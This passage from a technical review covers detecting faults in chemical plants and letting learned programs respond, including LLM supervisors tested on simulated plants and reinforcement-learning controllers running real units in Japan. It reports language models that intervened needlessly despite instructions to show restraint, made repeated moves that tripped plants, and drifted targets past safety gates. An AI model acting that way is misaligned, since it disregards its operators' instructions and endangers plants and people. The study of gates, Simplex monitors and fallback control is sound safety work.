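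The French electricity company EDF limits the number of warnings instead of relying only on a threshold. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks daily forecasts of electricity production, not plant sensor readings, against three years of history. Each day it sends experts a short list of the most abnormal cases, with their scores and times. It uses descriptive features of each day's curve because a black box is of little use to the experts. A fixed list length keeps their workload constant, but the list includes cases even when nothing is wrong and may leave out real problems on days when there are many.

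### Documented deployments

Few operators of chemical or gas plants have published how a learned detector performs in use. None of these accounts gives both a measured false-alarm rate and a measured detection rate from live operation:

| Plant and source | What it looks for | False alarms | Detection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eni column (Silvestri and colleagues) | Base temperature leaving its range | About 4 in 10 days | Almost all events | Replay |
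| Reliance compressors (Chakrabarti and colleagues) | Plugged impulse lines | No rate given | Up to 14 days' warning in one case | Replay, then live use |
| Slovnaft refinery (Fáber and colleagues) | Outliers in an isobutane reading | About 6 a day | 41% of constructed outliers | Replay |
| Seibu Oil refinery (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes) | Process and instrument abnormalities | No rate given | No rate given | Description of the design |

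Eni's column is the closest match to the running example and has the most complete figures. Its system was still being installed when Silvestri and colleagues wrote, with a first version due by the end of May 2022, so their figures are a forecast of live performance.

Suppliers' accounts add little evidence. A flyer from Azbil (2025), which sells an anomaly detection system, quotes a manager at Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's Niigata plant and reports that the system finds anomalies earlier than standard monitoring. A detector with a low threshold will nearly always do this, so the claim means little without a count of false alarms.

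Reliance is probably in the best position to publish error rates from live use. If each of its 50 transmitters has a detector that runs every 30 minutes, they make 2,400 decisions a day, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 2 or 3 false alerts a day across the company. Its maintenance staff flush the lines anyway and could record each time whether they found a blockage. A year of such records, including blockages that raised no alert, would give the rates of false alerts and missed blockages.

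## From a detected fault to an automatic response

An anomaly score measures how unusual the readings are. A program that acts on the plant also needs a diagnosis of the cause, because two faults with the same score can require opposite actions.

### One reading, two causes

Suppose the thermometer used to control steam to the methanol column starts reading 2 °C higher. As in the first section's example, the change may be real or an instrument error. If hotter feed has arrived, the controller is right to cut the steam. If the thermometer is wrong, cutting the steam cools a column that was running normally and lets methanol run down into the bottoms. The right response is then to switch the loop to manual and return the steam to its earlier flow rate.

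The table shows both cases before and after the controller reacts, assuming for simplicity that neighbouring trays warm and cool together:

| Case | Controlled thermometer | Neighbouring trays | Steam flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter feed, first minutes | +2 °C | +2 °C | Normal |
| Thermometer error, first minutes | +2 °C | Normal | Normal |
| Hotter feed, after the controller reacts | Normal | Normal | Low |
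| Thermometer error, after the controller reacts | Normal | −2 °C | Low |

At each stage, the controlled thermometer and the steam flow look the same in both cases, and only the neighbouring trays differ. A detector that read only the thermometer and the steam flow would therefore give both cases the same score.

In a cooled reactor, acting on a false temperature reading can be dangerous. If the thermometer reads high, the controller adds cooling, so the reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up, which may later react all at once. If it reads low, the controller reduces cooling while the real temperature climbs. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor vulnerabilities, explains that a feedback loop compensates for any deviation the sensor shows, real or false. One instrument can also serve several loops. In the laboratory column of Arweiler and colleagues, a thermometer in the reboiler liquid is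 the reference for three heating jackets, so an error in it would disturb all three.

To respond without an operator, a program has to isolate the cause, estimate its size, choose an action, check the action against limits, carry it out, verify the effect and hand control back.

### Isolating the cause

Contribution plots, which show how much each sensor adds to the score, are the usual starting point. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) used them to test the whole sequence on a simulated plant with a reactor that makes acetone from isopropanol and a ten-tray column that separates the product. Their detector applies PCA to 34 measurements and the outputs of eight controllers, and confirms a fault when three consecutive readings, taken half a minute apart, exceed the limit. When they made a reactor pressure sensor read low, the detector confirmed the fault within a minute, and that sensor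 dominated the contributions. The SPE rose first, and T² rose clearly only about half an hour later, once the false reading had upset the control of the reactor. The contributions therefore identify the source of a fault best in the first minutes, before the controller spreads its effects to other variables.

A contribution plot lists the symptoms of a fault. A causal graph adds arrows from causes to effects, for example from the steam valve to the steam flow, the tray temperatures and the product purity, so a program can search backwards for a single cause that explains all the abnormal readings. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) combines the two ideas on the Tennessee Eastman process, but replaces the classical contributions with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. Feedback loops complicate the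 search because their arrows run in circles, as when a temperature change moves a valve that then changes the temperature.

A bank of models compares the readings with those each possible fault would produce, while estimating the fault's size. Suppose that after the controller has reacted, the controlled thermometer reads 0.0 °C from normal and its two neighbours read 1.9 and 2.1 °C low, with random noise of 0.3 °C.

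- Model 1: the controlled thermometer reads high by b, which predicts deviations of 0, −b and −b. The best fit is b = 2.0 °C, with a misfit of (0² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 0.3² = 0.2.
- Model 2: this part of the column has cooled by c, which predicts −c for all three. The best fit is c = 1.33 °C, with a misfit of (1.33² + 0.57² + 0.77²) / 0.3² = 30.

The first model fits far better, and its estimate of 2.0 °C is the correction to the reading. The third thermometer makes this possible, because a disagreement between only two would not reveal which is wrong. The method can still fail if the bank has no model of the real fault, so a program should not act when even the best model fits poorly.

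If several models fit about equally well, the program can make a small test change to the plant. A brief change in steam would expose a stuck thermometer, because its reading would not change. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) calculates test signals that stay within an energy limit and disturb the plant as little as possible. In a simulated feedback loop, the method identified the correct model among five nearly identical ones after 400 time steps.

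Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, made small random changes to the purge setpoint of the Tennessee Eastman simulator. They then compared how three variables responded under normal conditions, after a loss of the A feed and after a jump in cooling water temperature. Even after the feed loss, the individual responses of reactor pressure and the cooling valve stayed within their normal 95% bands. A joint test of all three variables clearly separated the feed loss from normal operation (p < 0.0001) and did not flag the cooling water change, for which the controller could compensate. Each run took ten hours, which is fast enough to diagnose a fouling condenser but far too slow for a loss of reflux.

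Even with good tools, the first guess is often wrong. Vyas and Mercangöz tested three ways of diagnosing 20 fault scenarios at the moment of detection. A rule-based method ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, and two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, did so in 15 and 18. Half of the scenarios contained two or three faults, and naming any one of them counted as correct. One common error was confusing a restricted vent with a faulty pressure sensor. All three methods had a true fault among their top three guesses every time, which is useful to an operator who can check all three, but a program that responds automatically has to choose one.

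### Fault-tolerant control

Fault-tolerant control aims to keep a plant running acceptably with a fault present. In the passive form, engineers design one controller that can cope with a chosen set of faults. In the active form, the control system changes after a diagnosis, and engineers call this change reconfiguration. For the faulty thermometer, the system could subtract 2.0 °C from the reading, although the instrument may drift further. It could instead estimate the temperature from the neighbouring trays, or stop using the temperature loop and keep the steam in a fixed ratio to the feed.

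*The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) gives a small example with three measured velocities. One sensor develops a bias at 50 seconds, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate picks it up. The controller switches at 125 seconds, a time the researchers chose, and compensates well for the bias. The example shows that reconfiguration works after a correct diagnosis, but it does not test whether a detector can trigger the switch.

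Other faults require switching to different equipment or a different operating point. If a pump trips, its standby must start. If a fault cannot be repaired immediately, safe parking moves the plant to an intermediate state where it can wait, instead of shutting it down.

Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested how much the choice of response matters. The study ran 64 disturbances on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and gave each the same five responses in turn. The table shows how often the plant kept running:

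| Disturbance | Do nothing | Correct the feed ratios | Turn on pressure overrides | Cut production 25% | Add cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed composition | 9% | 100% | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| Feed loss | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Several at once | 36% | 91% | 100% | 36% | 36% |

The overrides are extra control loops that reduce production as reactor pressure approaches its limit. After a feed loss, adding cooling did slightly worse than doing nothing, while cutting production worked every time. Cutting production did not help when the feed composition changed.

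The overrides worked against every fault, so a diagnosis was hardly necessary to avoid a trip. A classifier that named the right fault only 52% of the time still led to a successful response in all 16 of its test cases. Plant designers can therefore look for a response that is tolerable whichever fault is real. For the thermometer, holding a fixed steam-to-feed ratio comes close to this. If the column really is slightly hot, the product gets a little wetter for a while, and if the thermometer is wrong, the column runs almost normally.

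### Checking, verifying and handing back

A program can check a proposed action against rules or in a simulation, and the two methods catch different errors. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that a temperature setpoint can lie within its permitted range and still be unreachable because the cooling valve is already fully open. A rule check would pass that setpoint, and only a simulation would show the problem.

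One run in *OperAItor* shows how much harm a permitted action can do. A drum that collects condensate was leaking, and a language model lowered the drum's level setpoint. This drained more liquid, and the plant tripped after about 23 minutes instead of 46.

After the action, the program has to compare the plant's actual course with the predicted one. The action itself makes the readings unusual, so the detector needs some tolerance. The system described in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) does not count expected transients as new faults unless they cross a hard safety limit. That is sensible, but a second fault during the transient would go unnoticed until it became severe.

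Handing back control takes care too. If the program has held the steam valve at a fixed position u, the normal controller would otherwise jump to its own idea of the right position. Vyas and Mercangöz avoid this by setting the controller's stored correction, its integral term, to

I = u − b − K × e

where b is the valve's normal position, K the gain and e the current deviation from the setpoint. The controller's first output, b + K × e + I, is then exactly u. Their safety trips also require some margin before they reset. The column trips at a pressure of 1.35 bar, and nobody can reset it until the pressure falls below 1.28.

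### What changes when a detector acts

When a program acts on a false alarm, it causes a real disturbance in the plant. If there were three false alarms a day and the program cut the feed by a quarter for an hour each time, the plant would lose about 3% of its production.

Alhazmi measured how often language models intervene unnecessarily. Four configurations supervised the Tennessee Eastman simulator through disturbances that ordinary control could handle. They intervened in 40 of 60 runs, even though they were instructed to show restraint and had an exact six-hour forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. In one run, five separate moves set off a swing in the liquid levels that drained a vessel and tripped the plant.

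Acting also moves the plant away from the normal operation the detector was trained on. The detector in *OperAItor* was trained on operation at full load, 85% and 70%. If a response cut the feed to 40%, the detector would probably stay in alarm because of the response, and a program that responds to every alarm would act again. Vyas and Mercangöz at first allowed a new decision every five minutes for as long as the alarm lasted. When a hydrogen vent lost capacity, GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint. The plant tripped at about 237 minutes, after the vent fault had cleared. A second version made one decision per fault and made another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed.

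An automatic response can also hide the evidence for a fault, just as ordinary feedback loops do. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) describes how this can happen when the response raises the detection threshold. Suppose an engineer knows a valve's effect to within 5%. If the controller moves the valve by 10 units, the detector has to tolerate an error of 0.5, so it can still detect a fault with an effect of 1 unit. If the controller moves the valve by 40 units, the tolerance rises to 2 and the detector misses the same fault. Large moves can also make a fault easier to detect, if the fault's effect grows faster than the tolerance.

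If cutting the feed returns the readings to normal, the program may restore the feed, which would bring back the fault and start the cycle again. The program should therefore keep its response in place until someone has confirmed the repair.

### A threshold for each action

An earlier section set the detector's threshold by expected cost. The same reasoning gives each action its own threshold. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the loss if nobody acts, e the chance that the action prevents this loss, and C the cost of the action. Acting is better than doing nothing if

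p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L)

At the prices that Vyas and Mercangöz assume, their plant earns about 720 dollars an hour, and each stop costs 20,000 dollars for shutdown and restart. Cutting the feed by a quarter for an hour then costs roughly 180 dollars. Suppose that the fault would cause 200,000 dollars of damage, that cutting the feed prevents this half the time, and that a shutdown always prevents it. The expected costs are:

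| Probability that the fault is real | Do nothing | Cut the feed | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 | $280 | $20,000 |
| 4% | $8,000 | $4,180 | $20,000 |
| 30% | $60,000 | $30,180 | $20,000 |

Slowing the feed becomes worthwhile when the probability that an alarm is real reaches 0.18%, while shutting down becomes the best choice only above about 20%. In the earlier example, which had about 22 false alarms for each real one, an alarm had a 4% chance of being real. Such an alarm would justify slowing the feed but not shutting down.

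The shutdown threshold should be even higher, because the calculation leaves out the hazards of restarting. It should be lower if people could be hurt. The very low threshold for cutting the feed assumes that the cut does no harm. That is reasonable for one move but not for a series, as the vent fault showed. Another option is to wait for more readings. If the process safety time is an hour, waiting ten minutes may raise p from 4% to 50% or bring it close to zero, and the delay does little harm.

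The program in *ChemSafeAI+* (2026) can send a shutdown signal when an anomaly score passes a set severity, if the plant configures it to do so. The evaluation used 5,000 synthetic operating conditions from ammonia synthesis, so it provides little evidence of the cost of false shutdowns in a running plant.

ADMIT, one of the checking methods in *OperAItor*, sets different requirements for different actions. A setpoint change requires relevant evidence and a check that the measurement behind it is sound, which the faulty thermometer would fail. Opening the reactor's blowdown valve also requires evidence about pressure and a plan for recovery. When a test agent made 20 proposals designed to break such rules, ADMIT blocked 12.

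### Limits on moves and a fallback controller

The simplest way to bound a learned program is to restrict what it can do. Alhazmi's language models can change nine setpoints within fixed ranges and step sizes, switch on existing control loops, start one of four prepared procedures, or order a shutdown. They cannot operate valves directly, and they can make at most 12 decisions in 48 hours. A simulator tests most proposals over the next six hours and rejects any that would cause a trip or make one happen sooner. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) applies a similar restriction to a polymerisation reactor. The learned part adjusts the numbers in the operating recipe, while conventional controllers still regulate the temperature.

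Such limits do not make a sequence of moves safe. Three of Alhazmi's 156 supervised runs ended in a trip caused by the level in the same vessel, even though each move had passed the check. The effects built up over 10 to 22 hours, but the simulation covered only six. In the main configuration, all 39 runs still finished without the simulation check, or without any checks, because that model hardly ever proposed anything the checks would have rejected.

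The Simplex architecture adds a way to take control back. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller whose behavior nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to keep the plant safe, not perform well. Once the plant is safe and stable, the monitor can return control to the learned controller, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

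The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover the plant. The xylene column from the first section runs at 0.6 bar and trips at 0.9. Suppose its pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar a minute, the monitor checks once a minute, and the safe controller needs three minutes to stop a rise. The pressure could climb 0.2 bar in the four minutes after a check, so the monitor must switch at 0.7 bar. If the safe controller needed six minutes, the pressure could climb 0.35 bar in seven minutes, and the monitor would have to switch at 0.55 bar. That is below the normal pressure, so the learned controller could never run.

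In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) identify the main limit of Simplex as the need to restrict the learned controller to what engineers can prove the safe controller can handle. Their remedy, developed for mobile robots, is to choose among several safe controllers according to the situation. They also note that the main alternative, a filter that corrects each unsafe move, can make the control signal chatter.

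For the thermometer fault, the safe controller must not use the thermometer. The fixed steam-to-feed ratio meets this condition, but a simple temperature controller does not, even if it is well proven. The monitor also needs independent evidence. Safety standards place the same requirement on shutdown systems.

### A gate on a simulated distillation column

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a language model with limited control over a standard simulated column with 40 stages. Every five minutes, the model proposed new purity targets for the top and bottom products. A gate ran a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead with these targets and checked nine limits. If the copy crossed a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted targets. The test included no anomaly detector because Rosenthal dropped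 the planned one after failing to transfer it from Tennessee Eastman data.

After the feed rose by 20% at one operating point, in 6 of 10 runs the model without a gate repeatedly reset its target to the column's drifting composition. In one run, the light component in the bottoms was heading for 69% instead of 1%. Rosenthal measured error as the distance from the intended purities, summed over time. The gate reduced the median error from 6.4 to 0.49, close to the roughly 0.38 of conventional model predictive control.

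The gate limited the damage but did not repair it. Each early step of the drift passed all nine checks, so the last accepted target had already drifted by the time the gate intervened. In one run, the gate blocked the model's return to the correct target because the sudden move would have required a negative flow. A Simplex design would avoid part of this by falling back on a controller that does not depend on the learned controller's past decisions. Changing one line of the model's instructions eliminated the drift in all 10 runs.

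A badly placed limit caused 534 of the 590 blocks. The gate's upper limit on top purity was 99%, the same as the intended purity, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, the gate rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs and ended them, even though the proposal was the correct target. Product that is slightly too pure is wasteful but not dangerous, so a plant would need to keep such limits separate from safety limits.

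Even without the drift, the model suited only some tasks. Compared with model predictive control, the error was 2.8 times smaller when the column started far from its target, but about ten times larger after ordinary feed disturbances.

### Detection connected to action

*OperAItor* comes closest to a full chain from learned detector to action. PCA raises the alarm, a diagnosis follows, and a language model chooses among permitted actions such as starting a standby pump or changing a setpoint. Separate trips always override it. Without the model, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops with different checks on the model's proposals:

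| Check before an action | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, one decision per event | Llama 3.2 3B, one decision per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| A second opinion from the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation 30 minutes ahead | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| ADMIT rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| ADMIT rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The checks helped most where the model was weak or could act repeatedly. Two larger open models stopped the plant in seven or eight scenarios regardless of the check. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance.

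The reduction from 18 stops is large, but much of it may not need a language model. Most configurations failed to prevent a stop in seven scenarios, which involved a failed condenser or a leaking drum. Of the other 11 scenarios that stopped without help, eight involved a tripped pump with a healthy standby. A fixed rule that starts the standby would probably prevent most of those eight stops, but the study did not include one for comparison.

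Alhazmi compared language models with conventional control. In 39 runs of 48 hours, the plant tripped 15 times under basic control and between zero and two times under the four language model configurations. A conventional set of advanced control loops had no trips and never intervened needlessly, and the language models produced 6 to 12% less than it did. Those loops had been tuned for this process over decades. The language models were better at diagnosis than a simple table of alarm rules. The best two ended with the right cause in about two-thirds of runs, compared with 8% for the table.

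Both studies gave the program an unrealistic advantage in simulation, since the copy used for checking matched the plant exactly. *OperAItor* also stopped the plant's clock while the program computed each decision. After a reflux pump fails, the simulated column trips in 6.9 minutes, and detection takes about two of those minutes. One configuration averaged 405 seconds (6.8 minutes) per decision, so on a running clock it would have started the standby pump too late.

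*From Detection to Action* reports a simpler test on a simulated mixing unit, where the program receives the correct diagnosis. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in 51. The 60 runs appear to include 10 without a fault, which would put GPT-4o-mini at 41 of 50 on actual faults. It failed in 4 of the 10 sensor-fault runs because it sent liquid through a bypass when the normal route was still usable.

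### Acting without an operator

Speed is the strongest reason to leave out the operator. Under Bridges's rule, an operator with 6.9 minutes until the trip has about three and a half minutes to respond, less than the minimum for a response from the control room. Vyas, Gill and colleagues write in *From Detection to Action* that operators' expertise also varies between shifts. An automatic response works the same way at any hour. At an unstaffed site, the nearest technician may be an hour away when a fault will become dangerous in 30 minutes.

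Fixed logic already meets much of the need for automatic response. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues advises against language models where existing rules cover the problem, where the possible faults are few, or where the plant must react within milliseconds. That leaves slower, unforeseen faults, for which engineers can prepare neither a rule nor a realistic test. An operator facing such a fault can read a gauge on the column or ask a colleague who has just closed a valve, but a language model has only the sensor data and its instructions.

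Automation also changes the operators who remain. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", in which people who no longer run a process lose practice but must take over when it is most difficult. A program that hands over whenever it is unsure is designed to put operators in this position. In a small pilot on four scenarios, Alhazmi measured the share of time that a language model could run the plant without handing it to an operator. The share was 100% with an exact simulation and 85% with a simulation that did not know the disturbance. Adding a cautious rule against needless action reduced it to 41%. A remote site with that program would still need someone on call to take over a disturbed plant at short notice.

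## Learned controllers in operating chemical plants

The language models in the previous section acted only on simulated plants, but learned programs already move valves directly on at least three real production units, all in Japan. At other sites, such as Evonik Oxeno's plants in Germany and Belgium, they recommend settings and operators make the changes. Nearly all the published evidence comes from the companies that build or use these systems. Most of it concerns keeping a unit steady and economical during normal operation, which is a different task from responding to a fault.

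### How reinforcement learning works

The best-documented controller runs the butadiene column at Yokkaichi described earlier. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at almost the same temperature. Waste heat and steam supply its energy, and it is hard to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid level steady, especially when rain or snow suddenly changes the outside temperature. Feedback loops and model predictive control had not solved the problem, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

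Yokogawa replaced the manual adjustments with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which moves bring the most reward over time. Engineers first define three things:

- The state is the set of readings that describes the current situation. For this column it includes the feed rate, the temperature and the amount of product.
- The action is what the program may change, here the positions of the two valves.
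- The reward is a number that scores each result.

Yokogawa's announcements do not give the reward formula, but an invented one shows how such a formula works:

reward = −(level error)² − w × steam flow

The level error is in percentage points, the steam flow is in tonnes an hour, and the weight w sets how much a tonne of steam matters. Suppose the program can choose among three ways of running the column:

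| Operation | Level error | Steam flow | Reward if w = 10 | Reward if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly steam | 1 | 2.0 | −21 | −11 |
| More waste heat | 2 | 1.5 | −19 | −11.5 |
| Mostly waste heat | 4 | 1.2 | −28 | −22 |

The program learns to use more waste heat with a weight of 10 and to rely on steam with a weight of 5. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward the key to the method. Training optimizes only what the formula includes, so a program with this reward could learn to wear out a valve by moving it constantly.

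A move can also look good now and cause trouble later, so the program has to learn the value of a move and not just its immediate reward:

value of a move = reward now + γ × value of the best move in the next state

The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9. Opening the waste heat valve gives a reward of −19 now, but it moves the level away from its target, and the best value available afterwards is −60. Leaving the valve alone gives a reward of −21 and leads to a state with a value of −40. The value of opening the valve is −19 + 0.9 × (−60) = −73, and the value of leaving it alone is −21 + 0.9 × (−40) = −57, so leaving it alone is better. During training the program tries moves, compares each result with its estimate of the value, and corrects the estimate. Many of the early moves are bad, so training takes place on a simulator.

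Model predictive control also accounts for future effects, but it solves its optimisation problem again at every step. A trained controller has done most of the computation in advance and only has to pick the move with the highest estimated value. But its estimates are guesses in any state the simulator never reached, and the method does not flag those states.

Yokogawa's algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). It is "factorial" because it handles the valves separately instead of scoring every combination of their moves. With five possible moves per valve, two valves have 25 combinations, but nine have almost two million. According to Matsubara, FKDPP learns a robust way to control a plant in a limited number of trials, even with many sensors and valves.

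### From the simulator to the live column

Before the column project began in August 2020, Yokogawa had tried FKDPP on a set of three connected water tanks and on a simulated vinyl acetate plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), Yokogawa and the plant's owner, then part of JSR, prepared the program for the real column by building a simulator from the column's design information and training FKDPP on it. They then ran the program on past operating data to check whether it was stable and what it did when problems had occurred. These data covered a year, according to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes.

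This replay was a weaker test than a replay of a detector. A detector only reads the record, but a controller's moves would have changed what happened next, and the record shows only how the column responded to the operators' moves. The later tests on the live column therefore matter more. Engineers compared the program's recommendations with live data and asked experienced operators whether the recommendations were satisfactory. If a recommendation was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team went back to training the program.

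For about six months after that, operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the ones they accepted by hand. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they had roughly 17,500 chances to reject one. The companies' accounts do not include the number rejected, which would be a useful measure of the program's quality before it took control.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the program moved the valves itself. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product in those 840 hours. However, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the program, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Apparently they were told no, so the absence of takeovers partly reflects a decision to let the trial continue.

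Fixed rules limited the program's output, and the control system's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment worked as before. The companies also planned how to respond if the program malfunctioned. Operators can switch it off and return to conventional operation at any time. But conventional operation of these two valves meant adjusting them by hand, so the fallback is a person rather than a simple controller like those in the previous section. After four years, some of the operators on shift may never have adjusted the valves by hand regularly.

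### Reported results at Yokkaichi

After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam and CO₂ than under manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the column's total steam consumption may have fallen by much less. Staff say the level stays within 5% of its target, and they hope to reduce this to about 2%.

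The companies' accounts of the shutdown differ. Yokogawa claims that the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, and presents this as evidence of its robustness. Plant staff and Yokogawa later described a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. The old version might have kept working, but the year of stable operation seems to have been achieved with the new one.

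According to Sakura, the program has now run for more than four years without problems related to the model. This is by far the longest published record for a controller of this kind, but it is modest statistical evidence. If such problems occur at a constant rate, four years without one shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less often than about once every 16 months.

Sakura's team at ENEOS Materials chose this column because it still needed frequent manual work and had a clear control objective and useful data. The team did not want to replace conventional controllers that worked well. The result shows that reinforcement learning can take over control of such a column, but gives little indication of how it would compare with a well-tuned conventional controller on an ordinary one.

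### Learned prediction at the Kawasaki refinery

The two other units are at the Kawasaki refinery of ENEOS Corporation, which belongs to the same group. Their controller, made by the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, learns from historical records, supplemented by simulated data, to predict future sensor readings and the valve moves that will be needed (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI*, 2021). It resembles model predictive control with a learned model and does not use reinforcement learning. In an example from the first trial, the program predicted that a product property would exceed its upper limit if nobody acted, and moved a valve in time to prevent it.

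| | Butadiene unit, two-day trial in 2021 | Butadiene unit, since January 2023 | Crude oil distillation unit, since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used for prediction or monitoring | Not stated | 363 | 930 |
| Key quantities monitored | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Valves moved | 12 | 9 | 13 |

The butadiene system went into continuous operation with about half as many key quantities as in the trial and three fewer valves. Preferred Networks (2023) does not explain the change. The company may have found a smaller system easier to make reliable.

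The crude oil unit is the harder test because a refinery regularly switches from one crude oil to another, which changes the normal relations between the sensors. Preferred Networks (2024) reports that the program kept the unit stable during these switches. Switches are large disturbances, but they are planned, and the refinery's records contain many examples to learn from.

ENEOS's undated page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that both units are in regular operation and that the system outperforms manual operation in economy, stability and efficiency. Neither company gives the gain as a percentage in these announcements, so outsiders cannot compare it with the gain at Yokkaichi.

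The program's output goes straight to the plant, and the operators monitor it. The ministries' 2021 summary lists requirements that the two companies set during development. The program's output had to stay within a safe range, and the interlocks and safety valves had to remain independent of it. The companies also wanted disturbances to cause as close to zero alarms as possible. The program also had to announce when the plant had entered an "unknown field", meaning conditions outside its training data. The companies limited how often it could mistake unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones, which is a cap on missed detections. In effect, a learned anomaly detector supervises a learned controller. The summary does not give the value of the limit, and the requirement it lists is only to announce unfamiliar conditions, not to choose a response.

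### Recommendations at Evonik Oxeno

Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical company Evonik, uses a learned program called COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One use is separating 1-butene from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons, which takes a lot of energy. Evonik wrote in its magazine in November 2026 that it didn't train the program on historical data alone because a plant's records cover only a fraction of its possible states, some of which have never occurred.

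Engineers instead built a physical simulation of the process and checked it against operating data. They ran more than a million operating scenarios on it and trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Evonik calls these grey-box models because they combine physics with learning. The program reads live process data and within seconds shows operators a recommended operating point on a dashboard. Operators make the final decision, so the program has less authority than the controllers in Japan.

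A million scenarios are only enough to cover every combination of six quantities at ten levels each, although a learned model can interpolate between the levels. Describing faults, such as a biased thermometer or a fouled reboiler, would add more quantities. If the simulations left out a fault, the recommendations during that fault would be for a healthy column.

Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications and over 8.8% less CO₂. If all the CO₂ came from the steam, the two percentages would be about equal, so the CO₂ figure probably includes other savings or is calculated on a different basis. The steam saving comes partly from running with smaller safety margins on product quality. Smaller margins leave less room for a fault to develop, so a plant that saves energy this way benefits more from early detection.

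### What a learned controller does when something breaks

A controller for normal operation receives a target and computes moves to reach it. During a fault, someone first has to decide whether the target still makes sense and whether the readings are accurate. The published descriptions of the Yokkaichi and Kawasaki controllers don't describe either one making these decisions.

If the level transmitter on the butadiene column slowly drifted until it read 10 points too high, the program, like an ordinary level controller, would let the real level fall to keep the reading on target. Independent alarms and interlocks would have to catch the error. The program might detect the drift indirectly if other readings became inconsistent, but only if its training included such cases, and nobody has published a test of this. The closest thing to a test is the check of what the program did when problems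 had occurred in the historical data, but Yokogawa does not describe the result.

Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as a program that can deal "to a certain extent" with situations that are new to it. The evidence from Yokkaichi supports this for weather and daily changes in the feed. These were new combinations of familiar disturbances, and the equipment was working in all of them.

A learned controller can also make anomalies harder for a learned detector to identify. Plant staff at Yokkaichi point out that FKDPP can operate the two valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. A detector trained on data from the years of manual control would therefore have received a new pattern of valve movements in January 2022 and might have raised a false alarm. The company would have had to collect new data on normal operation after the controller took over, and again after the new version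 in April. Like any feedback loop, the controller can also hide a slow fault.

### Agents for the control room

In 2026 several suppliers began selling what they call agents for control rooms. An agent is a program that works through a task in several steps, and many agents use a language model to read documents, explain their findings and choose the next step. These products are meant to help detect and handle abnormal situations, which the controllers above do not do.

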